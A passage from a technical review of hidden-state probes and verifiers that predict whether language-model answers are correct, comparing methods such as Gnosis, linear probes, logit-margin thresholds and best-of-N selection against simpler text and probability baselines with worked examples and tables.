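Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds per answer, whether the length limit is 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, because its encoders only receive the shrunken inputs. One of the Skywork models took 930 milliseconds at the shorter limit and 2,465 at the longer one, because it has to process the whole answer. But the attention maps Gnosis uses are a practical obstacle, since a single head's map has 144 million entries at 12,000 tokens, and fast implementations of attention avoid storing it.

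A copy of Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B can also score answers from larger models in the same family. On trivia it reached 0.86 for the 4B Thinking model and 0.84 for the 8B model, compared with 0.89 and 0.86 for copies trained on those models. The three models' hidden states differ in length, so Gnosis presumably runs the larger model's answer through the small model and scores the resulting hidden states. If so, the transferred verifier has no access to the larger model's internals, and much of what it detects must be present in the text. Transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style.

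Gnosis was trained only on finished answers, but it predicted correctness almost as well after reading 40% of an answer as after reading all of it. Some of this early accuracy probably reflects the difficulty of the question, which probes can detect from the question alone.

Gnosis's high scores on mathematics call for similar caution. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard problems. Their probe, a small transformer that reads hidden states from each step of a solution, scored 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with such a classifier, so it is unclear how much of its 0.95 score comes from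 such features of the text.

### The mean difference, in two dimensions

Lee and colleagues took both factual and hallucinated responses from three existing datasets. They fed these to three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which did not generate any responses themselves. The probes used the hidden state at the last token.

The simplest probe used the difference between the average factual hidden state and the average hallucinated one, as Marks and Tegmark's did. Its AUROC averaged 0.834 over the nine combinations of model and dataset. A regularised logistic regression, a linear probe that penalises large weights, reached 0.952.

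A small example shows how one linear formula can beat another in this way. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and there are three correct and three incorrect answers.

| | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Incorrect answers | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | −1, −1, −1 |

The group averages are (5, 3) and (2, 3), so they differ only in the first number. Ranking the answers by that number puts the correct one higher in eight of the nine pairs, an AUROC of 0.89. The second number can't separate the groups by itself, because both have the same values. But the two numbers rise and fall together within each group, so subtracting the second from the first cancels variation unrelated to correctness and raises the AUROC to 1.0.

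Real hidden states have around 4,000 numbers, so finding the right subtraction means estimating how some eight million pairs of them vary together. A few thousand examples give noisy estimates, and the penalty on large weights limits the effect of that noise. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which computes the correction directly, with a standard technique for reducing the noise. It scored 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. They conclude that most of the signal's apparent complexity comes from this estimation problem.

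Removing the mean difference from every hidden state also lowered detection to 0.499. A linear probe would show this drop whatever else the hidden states contain, because once both groups have the same average, the best-fitting linear formula gives every answer the same score. In the example, removing the first number lowers the AUROC to 0.5, even though the second number had raised it from 0.89 to 1.0.

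The evidence against complex designs is better. On the same hidden states, a small neural network scored within 0.002 of the regularised regression in all nine cases. Lee and colleagues also built twelve other designs, and the eleven they could score on the same data reached only 0.68 to 0.89. Each of these designs tested a single idea, and some discarded the raw hidden states, so their low scores are weak evidence about a full system such as Gnosis. CLAP, a published verifier that applies attention across layers, did better, scoring 0.928. Averaging linear probes from five layers was the only addition that helped, and it scored 0.954.

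### Supplied answers and a model's own answers

The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues mostly compared formulas on the hidden states of one token, whereas Gnosis gains by reading more tokens. The single-token probe that Gnosis beat was already a neural network.

They also judged different kinds of answer, which makes a large difference. In a pilot test, Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write its own answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions. The mean-difference direction computed from the supplied answers ranked these with an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing, and was nearly perpendicular to the direction computed from the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to supplied answers.

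Training on a model's own answers helps, but the scores stay far below 0.952. *DECK* (2026) fitted a regularised logistic regression to the last token of Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers and obtained 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the layer. The training set was only about 250 answers, but the scores are close to the 0.71 that Ghasemabadi and Niu got with a single-token probe.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, explains part of the gap. On supplied answers, linear probes scored 0.904 to 1.000, and multilayer probes never differed from them by more than 0.01. Each prompt came with a true and a false answer, so the probes' training data was balanced and very clean. The wrong answers came from people, templates or other models rather than the base model. Methods that resample answers and measure their disagreement scored at most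 0.541 on these answers because they don't use the supplied answer.

It is less clear whether a linear formula is enough for a model's own answers. Bhandari and colleagues found that multilayer probes beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 on trivia, and damping the noise barely helped the linear one. But their labels put linear probes at a disadvantage. The target was 1 when a right answer was followed by "True" or a wrong answer was followed by "False". No weighted sum of whether the answer is right and which word follows it can separate these cases from the rest. They acknowledge that their multilayer probes may be succeeding by detecting whether the word matches the answer's correctness. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, also use a multilayer probe, but to score individual tokens in longer text.

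A more direct test would train a regularised linear probe on the middle-layer hidden state of the exact answer token, using the same answers that Gnosis scored. Gnosis reads only the last layer, which could matter because linear probes in Lee and colleagues' experiments scored 0.918 on the last layer and 0.952 on the best one.

### A language model as the verifier

*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) uses the most elaborate design, which gives hidden states to a second language model. It is made for diffusion language models, which produce an answer by revising many tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

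For each layer at each of the last eight steps, HIVE takes the hidden states of the last token and of up to 16 tokens that have just changed, and compresses them into a short summary. This produces 224 or 256 summaries, depending on the base model, from which a small trained network selects 16. An encoder converts these into vectors like the word embeddings that the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, normally receives, and HIVE places them before the question and answer. The verifier then writes a verdict, a type of error and a short rationale. HIVE computes the score from the verifier's probabilities for the two possible verdicts.

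Zhao and colleagues included a control that the Gnosis experiments lack, the same 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. For the base model Dream-7B on TriviaQA, the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.885, the selected hidden states alone gave 0.848, and the two together gave 0.924. Across two base models and three sets of questions, adding hidden states to the text raised the AUROC by 0.03 on average and the running time by 31%. The hidden states therefore contain a little information that the text-only verifier misses. On the same Dream-7B test, a far smaller network that read only the answer's average hidden state scored 0.888, slightly more than the text-only verifier.

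The written diagnoses deserve less trust than the scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also generated most of the training labels, so the judge and the verifier may make the same mistakes. In an audit of 120 answers, the automatic right-or-wrong labels matched human judgement 92.5% of the time, but the error types matched only 78%. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the rationales explain what the verifier detected in the hidden states.

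### Better detection and more correct answers

Neither Gnosis nor HIVE changed any answers in these tests. Ghasemabadi and Niu propose stopping bad answers early or passing the question to a stronger model, but they report no resulting gain in accuracy. Lee and colleagues came closest to showing such a gain. When they shifted Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states away from the hallucinated side, its choices on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA became more truthful. However, this steering experiment did not use a verifier's score to decide which answers to change.

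A rough calculation shows how much a more accurate verifier might help. Qwen3 1.7B answered about 376 of every 1,000 trivia questions correctly. Suppose that a verifier flags 10% of the right answers and that its scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. The single-token probe (AUROC 0.71) would then catch 193 of the 624 wrong answers, and Gnosis (0.87) would catch 388. If the system withholds flagged answers, 338 correct answers remain in either case, and accuracy on the questions it still answers is 44% with the probe and 59% with Gnosis. If it instead sends flagged questions to a source that gets half of them right, the total rises to about 454 correct answers with the probe and 551 with Gnosis.

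These totals also depend on which errors the verifier catches. Subhnil and colleagues restarted each wrong solution from many points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. At a threshold of 0.5, their probe on the 8-billion-parameter model missed 47% of the errors that the model could still recover from throughout the solution. It missed about 80% of the errors on problems that the model almost never solved from any point, where a stronger model is needed most.

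## A controlled test of whether hidden states reveal more than the output

A verifier can have a high AUROC even if it detects only what the base model's output already reveals. Token probabilities performed nearly as well as Gnosis on trivia answers from its strongest base model, and a few features of the text performed nearly as well as the probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained. If the output contains the same information, an engineer may be able to correct a model's answers without access to its hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether hidden states reveal more than the output, using logic questions with unambiguous one-word answers.

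### A model that always answers YES

The test used 600 logic problems in plain English, each with a list of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. An invalid conclusion was added to each problem, differing from the valid one by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed "not". Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, was given the premises and one of the two conclusions, and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed.

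It answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, which a program had generated from fixed rules.

A linear probe on the model's 18th layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 and labelled 90% of them correctly. The problems follow 30 logical patterns, each written for 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a pattern.

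Part of the probe's success does not depend on logic. A probe still scored 0.82 when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, presumably because many of the invalid conclusions sound implausible on their own. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped their roles. In those cases, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them.

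### The logit margin and its threshold

Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. For these questions, the logit margin is the difference between two of them:

margin = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the software picks the more likely of the two tokens, it outputs YES when the margin is above 0 and NO when it is below. The margin also equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of YES's probability to NO's, so a margin of 3 means that YES is about 20 times as likely as NO.

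Margins can rank conclusions well and still produce the same answer every time, as these six invented examples show.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.2 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Valid | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Invalid | 2.2 | YES (wrong) | NO |

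The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.89. But every margin is above 0, so the model answers YES each time and gets three out of six right. Moving the threshold to 2.9 makes five of the six answers right without changing the ranking.

Qwen3-0.6B's real margins had the same problem. Their AUROC was also 0.89, but all 1,200 were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. Researchers often describe a gap between a model's hidden states and its answers as hidden knowledge. Here most of that knowledge was already in the output probabilities, but the default threshold of 0 produced the same answer in all 1,200 cases.

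Villuri and colleagues corrected the threshold by fitting it on 29 patterns, then tested it on the 30th. The best value was about 2.93, so the corrected system answers YES only if YES is at least 19 times as likely as NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, though it did rely on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. An established method that estimates a model's bias by giving it meaningless placeholder text reached 56%.

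The correction produced 372 more right answers out of 1,200 without withholding any answers. This was possible because each question has only two possible answers. The correction used only the two logits from inside the model.

Like a linear probe, the margin has the form w·h + b, where h is the model's final hidden state. The model's own training has set the weights w, and b is 0. Correcting the threshold changes only b, while training a probe also changes w and lets the researcher choose a different layer.

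### Worked examples and changes of wording

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the correction. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above 0 to almost exactly 0, and accuracy rose to 81%. The margins' AUROC barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89, so the examples seem to have removed the bias towards YES rather than improved the model's logic. Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's.

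The right threshold depends on the prompt, so an engineer would have to refit it after changing the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, question wording, answer words and order of options, using five models from three families. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the margins' AUROC varied much less. A threshold fitted to one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar bias, but only 63% to 75% where the bias differed by two standard deviations.

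A new threshold can't fix an output that ranks examples backwards. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's margins had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

### Larger models

The probe's advantage over the logit margin nearly disappeared in larger models of the same family.

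| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing the likelier of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the YES and NO logits avoids this problem, again without a probe.

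The probe still had a small advantage. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 52 of them (63%). But the probe was right on 95.0% of all questions, only 22 more than the model, so it must have got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between the probe and the margin to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance.

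| Diagnosis | AUROC of the logit margin | AUROC of the probe | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A corrected threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | A verifier that reads the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither a new threshold nor a linear probe |

The third diagnosis is the least certain because a low score shows only that a linear formula could not extract the verdict from the layers tested. A more complex verifier might extract it, and a stronger model might solve the problem.

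To test the diagnoses, they designed a task in which the proposed answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to answer whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.50, as intended. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

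On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so any correction could recover little. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This was the largest gap in the study and the closest it came to finding concealment, but a probe this weak would correct few answers. If the scores of right and wrong positions form two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give about 65% accuracy with the probe and 56% with the margin.

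All of these tasks are artificial, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. The results show how a threshold can make a model appear to have hidden knowledge, but not how often this happens with ordinary questions.

### When the answer's appearance is enough

Most verifiers judge longer answers that the model has written itself. Villuri and colleagues therefore asked models to write the conclusions of the logic problems and used two stronger language models to grade the results. They compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and whether it looked complete.

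For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.95 under strict grading, compared with 0.82 for the hidden-state probe. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so their errors were easy to see. Such features would probably do much worse on trivia, where a wrong date looks just like a right one.

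The way researchers label answers can also inflate a probe's score. Villuri and colleagues counted 15.7% of answers as correct when they matched keywords, but only 5.5% under the stricter grading by language models. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, and hidden states contain information about wording, so a probe can predict the labels without detecting whether the answer is right. On the keyword labels, the probe scored 0.86 and the ten features scored 0.87.

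Probes that read only the prompt had a similar weakness. Four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe when tested on unfamiliar data.

### Common misconceptions

Hidden states are more useful when a model is confident and wrong. Cho and colleagues compared probes with three measures of uncertainty on TruthfulQA's misconception questions. The three were P(True), the spread of the model's token probabilities, and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Across four models, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94, while the uncertainty measures scored 0.44 to 0.64.

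The gap closed on other kinds of questions. For the base model Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues compared P(True) with a simple probe that tests whether a hidden state is closer to the average state for correct answers or for incorrect ones.

| Dataset | P(True) | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
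| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

In a separate comparison, P(True) scored 0.64 on TruthfulQA for the same model, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the probe was far ahead in both comparisons. Cho and colleagues explain that a model that has learned a misconception assigns it high confidence, so any measure of confidence favours the wrong answer.

The probe had an advantage over P(True) because it was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset. It may have learned to recognise what popular misconceptions have in common, which would fit with its poor performance on other datasets. Answer length doesn't explain the result, since a probe that used only length scored 0.54. The test also doesn't show how well a probe would detect misconceptions that a model writes itself, because the answers were supplied.

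### Confident errors about company accounts

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested models' own answers and trained the output measures on the same labels as the probe. The main test used about 6,100 questions from FinQA, where a model must find figures in a company filing and use them to calculate something, such as a percentage change. The three base models had 8 or 9 billion parameters.

Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these errors. The trained combination is a classifier that uses P(True) and three scores based on token probabilities.

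| Base model | Best single output measure | Trained combination | Probe on the question | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The probe's lead was largest when the model found the right figures but calculated wrongly, or gave a number with the wrong sign. On these errors, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.81, while the trained combination scored 0.47 to 0.61.

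Selecting confident answers puts the output measures at a disadvantage because it removes most of the variation in confidence that they depend on. Across all FinQA answers, the probe outperformed the trained combination by only 0.02 to 0.08. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, the two did not clearly differ overall, and the combination did better on low-confidence answers for all three models. Testing a probe trained on one dataset on the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

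Some of the probe's score doesn't come from anything the base model has learned. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and that probe still scored 0.63 in a pilot test on FinQA. A random network preserves some information about the text, so 0.63 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. The probe on the question did nearly as well as the probe on the answer, which suggests that much of the signal reflects how hard the question is. Wang did not test a classifier trained on the text, which might match the probe.

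The advantage is still large enough to help people who check answers. Qwen3-8B answered 70% of the FinQA questions correctly. If reviewers could check only 20% of its answers, they would catch 45% of the errors by choosing answers with the probe, 38% with the trained combination and 20% at random. If they corrected every error they caught, accuracy would rise to about 83% with the probe, 81% with the combination and 76% with random selection. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and the combination caught the same share of errors.

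### Baselines a verifier has to beat

A study should credit hidden states only after testing whether simpler information would produce the same score. The simplest alternative is a classifier trained on features of the question, such as its topic and difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct at most about three percentage points more accurately than such features did, a difference within the noise.

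A second baseline is a classifier trained on the text of the question and answer. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) compares such a classifier with a detector that combines hidden states, attention and other internal signals from Qwen3.5-9B. On question types used in training, the text classifier scored 0.83 and the detector 0.84. Testing only on these would have missed most of the benefit of internal access, because the gap was larger on three unfamiliar datasets, where the text classifier scored 0.77 to 0.85 and the detector 0.81 to 0.92.

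Output probabilities are the third baseline, and a fair test should combine them with other visible information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) trained a classifier on the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. It then measured how much hidden states added to this classifier for two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

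In one task, models had to give the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and invented numbers counted as errors. Hidden states added at most about 0.004 to the AUROC. There was little room for improvement, since the catalogue number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98 for one model. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.06 for the Llama model, but only 0.04 once the classifier could also use the model's full response, so comparing against a weak baseline would have exaggerated their value.

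*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models. The remaining 40% could not be recovered from the output.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers sometimes works better, but it takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues found that the best method of this kind scored 0.92 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.87 for their detector, and needed ten extra answers per question.

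A study claiming that a model's own hidden states contain special information should also train a probe on a different model that reads the same text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses this comparison to separate general features of a question from information specific to the model answering it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected hallucinations using the hidden states of a model that had not written the text. The copy of Gnosis that scored answers from larger models also suggests that judging an answer may not require the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

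A probe that only matches these baselines can still be worth using because it adds almost no computation. P(True) requires a second pass through the model, and checking agreement requires generating several complete answers. Outside engineers can't read a closed model's hidden states, so they have to rely on the text, repeated sampling and any token probabilities the provider supplies.

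## Choosing the best of many sampled answers

A model's answer to the same question can vary because the software picks tokens partly at random. A system can use this variation to raise accuracy without a second source of answers. It samples N answers, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N selection. (The same step works on several proposed corrections of one answer.)

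Majority voting returns the most common answer among the samples, so it needs no verifier. A verifier can beat it only by picking right answers that the model gives less often than some wrong answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) illustrates this with a separate scoring model. On grade-school mathematics problems where most samples were right, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the scoring model 92.7%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the scoring model cut the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1% across all the problems.

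### Hidden knowledge and the score K

A verifier that reads hidden states might find correct answers that voting misses. Orgad and colleagues found early evidence that a probe can improve accuracy by choosing among 30 sampled answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues later studied the question more systematically in *Inside-Out* (2025), starting with a definition of what a model knows.

K is calculated for one question and one method of scoring answers. It is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This is the same as the AUROC within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. By this measure, a model has "hidden knowledge" if a scoring method that reads its hidden states gives a higher average K than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

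One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives four scores for six candidate answers from Gemma-2-9B. Answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the next column shows this probability adjusted for length.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
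|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and lowers K to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores above two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8.

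The probe's highest score is 0.465, so a system that returned only answers scoring above 0.5 would withhold the right answer here, but best-of-N selection would return it.

### A thousand samples per question

Gekhman and colleagues used four kinds of question: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these because such questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. For every question, they generated one answer greedily, by taking the most probable token at each step, and sampled 1,000 more at random. Another language model graded the answers. To calculate K, they also added the reference answer by hand on the 64% of questions where no sample matched it.

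Their linear probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer together. For each model, they chose 2,000 training questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, obtained by making the sampling more random. Each question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the probe could not succeed by learning which questions were easy.

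The probe had a higher average K than every output-based score for all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output-based score's, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score in every case and did especially well on Llama. Much of the knowledge missing from Llama's answers can therefore be recovered by asking it to check an answer, just as a corrected threshold recovered most of the apparent hidden knowledge in Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

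The table shows what happened to accuracy when each score chose the final answer.

| Method of choosing | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
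| Perfect selector | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe raised accuracy by 2.5 points over the greedy answer, a relative gain of 12%. It beat answer probability, which needs no training, by only 1.4 points. P(True) had the best K among the output-based scores, but the comparison does not include it as a selector, so the probe's lead over the strongest output-based method may be smaller than 1.4 points.

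The size of a model's hidden knowledge, measured by its gap in K, did not predict how much selection helped. Gemma had the largest gap but gained one point over its greedy answer, while Llama had the smallest and gained 3.3 points. K counts all pairs of right and wrong answers equally, whereas selection depends only on which answer ranks first. The candidate sets held about 60 wrong answers for every right one. At that ratio, if a question has one right answer, a K of 0.95 means three wrong answers rank above it, and the system returns one of those.

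### Right answers that never appear

A selector can return only an answer that the model has sampled. Its accuracy is therefore the product of two shares:

accuracy = (questions with at least one right sample) × (those on which it picks a right one)

On average, 44.3% of the questions had at least one right sample. On these questions, the probe picked a right answer 53% of the time and voting did so 50% of the time. The probe's accuracy over all questions was about 23.7%. Out of 1,000 questions, the probe missed about 206 because it picked a wrong sample when a right one was available. No selector could have answered another 557 correctly, because all their samples were wrong.

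More sampling would turn up a right answer to few of those questions. If a right answer has probability p on each draw, its chance of appearing at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, it is almost certain to appear in 1,000 samples. If p is one in 10,000, its chance of appearing in 1,000 samples is about 10%, and it takes around 6,900 samples to reach 50%. Extra samples also add new wrong answers, which the selector must reject. When Mistral answered questions about authors, the last 200 of its 1,000 samples added only 0.3 percentage points to the total probability of the answers found so far.

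Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much this limit lowers accuracy by adding the missing reference answers to the probe's choices. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. On 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers conclude that models encode some facts they practically never generate.

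The probe's training may also explain part of this result. The correct training examples matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise neatly worded answers. A reference answer added by hand would have the same neat wording. Even with the reference answer available, the probe chose a wrong answer on 68% of the questions.

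### A well-calibrated probe and majority voting

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found almost no benefit from using a probe to choose answers. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Their linear probe reads the last hidden state before the answer begins. They trained it on one answer to each of about 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets.

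The probe did very well on the usual measures. On Qwen's TriviaQA answers, its AUROC was 0.948 and its expected calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the confidence the model stated in its text. On EntityQuestions, the dataset from which Gekhman and colleagues took their questions, the calibration error was 0.014 for the probe and 0.529 for the stated confidence.

The results were very different when Xi and colleagues drew 32 samples per question and returned the one with the highest probe score.

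| Base model and dataset | Majority vote | Highest probe score | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 7.7% | 7.4% | 24.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 72.8% | 71.7% | 84.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 23.7% | 23.1% | 36.3% |
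| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 40.5% | 40.6% | 63.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 7.8% | 7.2% | 26.2% |

Voting won in five of the eight comparisons and led by about half a point on average for each model. Reading a different layer would have made little difference, since the probe's selection accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 of Qwen's layers.

### Easy questions and right answers

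A probe can have an almost perfect AUROC and still be almost useless for selecting answers, because AUROC normally pools the answers to all questions. Suppose a model always answers question A correctly and question B wrongly, and a probe scores every answer to A near 0.9 and every answer to B near 0.1. Every right answer then scores above every wrong one, so the pooled AUROC is 1.0. But best-of-N selection chooses among answers to the same question, which here are all right or all wrong, so accuracy stays at 50% whichever answers it picks.

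Selection matters only on questions that draw both right and wrong answers, such as question C in this invented example.

| Question | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 | none |
| B | none | 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60, 0.55 |

The four right answers and five wrong ones make 20 pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 18 of them, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The other two pairs come from question C, the only question with both right and wrong answers to choose from. Both wrong answers to C score above the right one, so the system returns a wrong answer. Within-question AUROC uses only these two pairs and is 0.

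Xi and colleagues' probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.650 on Qwen and 0.637 on Ministral. On TriviaQA, it reached 0.743 for Qwen, far below the pooled AUROC of 0.948. Counting how often each answer appeared among ten samples ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well, at 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral, which explains why voting performed about as well as the probe. Choosing among samples also couldn't affect accuracy on most TriviaQA questions, because Qwen gave both right and wrong answers in ten attempts on only 266 of the 1,000.

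A rough calculation shows how much the difference between the two measures matters. Suppose one of five samples is right and the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. A probe with a within-question AUROC of 0.95 would pick the right sample about 86% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.65, a probe would do so about 35% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

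An AUROC of 0.65 also fits the earlier results from Servedio and colleagues, whose classifiers were 56% to 59% accurate on questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. With the same bell curves, the best threshold would give about 61% accuracy. One possible reason for the low accuracy, from earlier work discussed in *Masked by Consensus*, is that a model's hidden states can look the same when it recalls a wrong fact as when it answers correctly.

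### Probability in place of correctness

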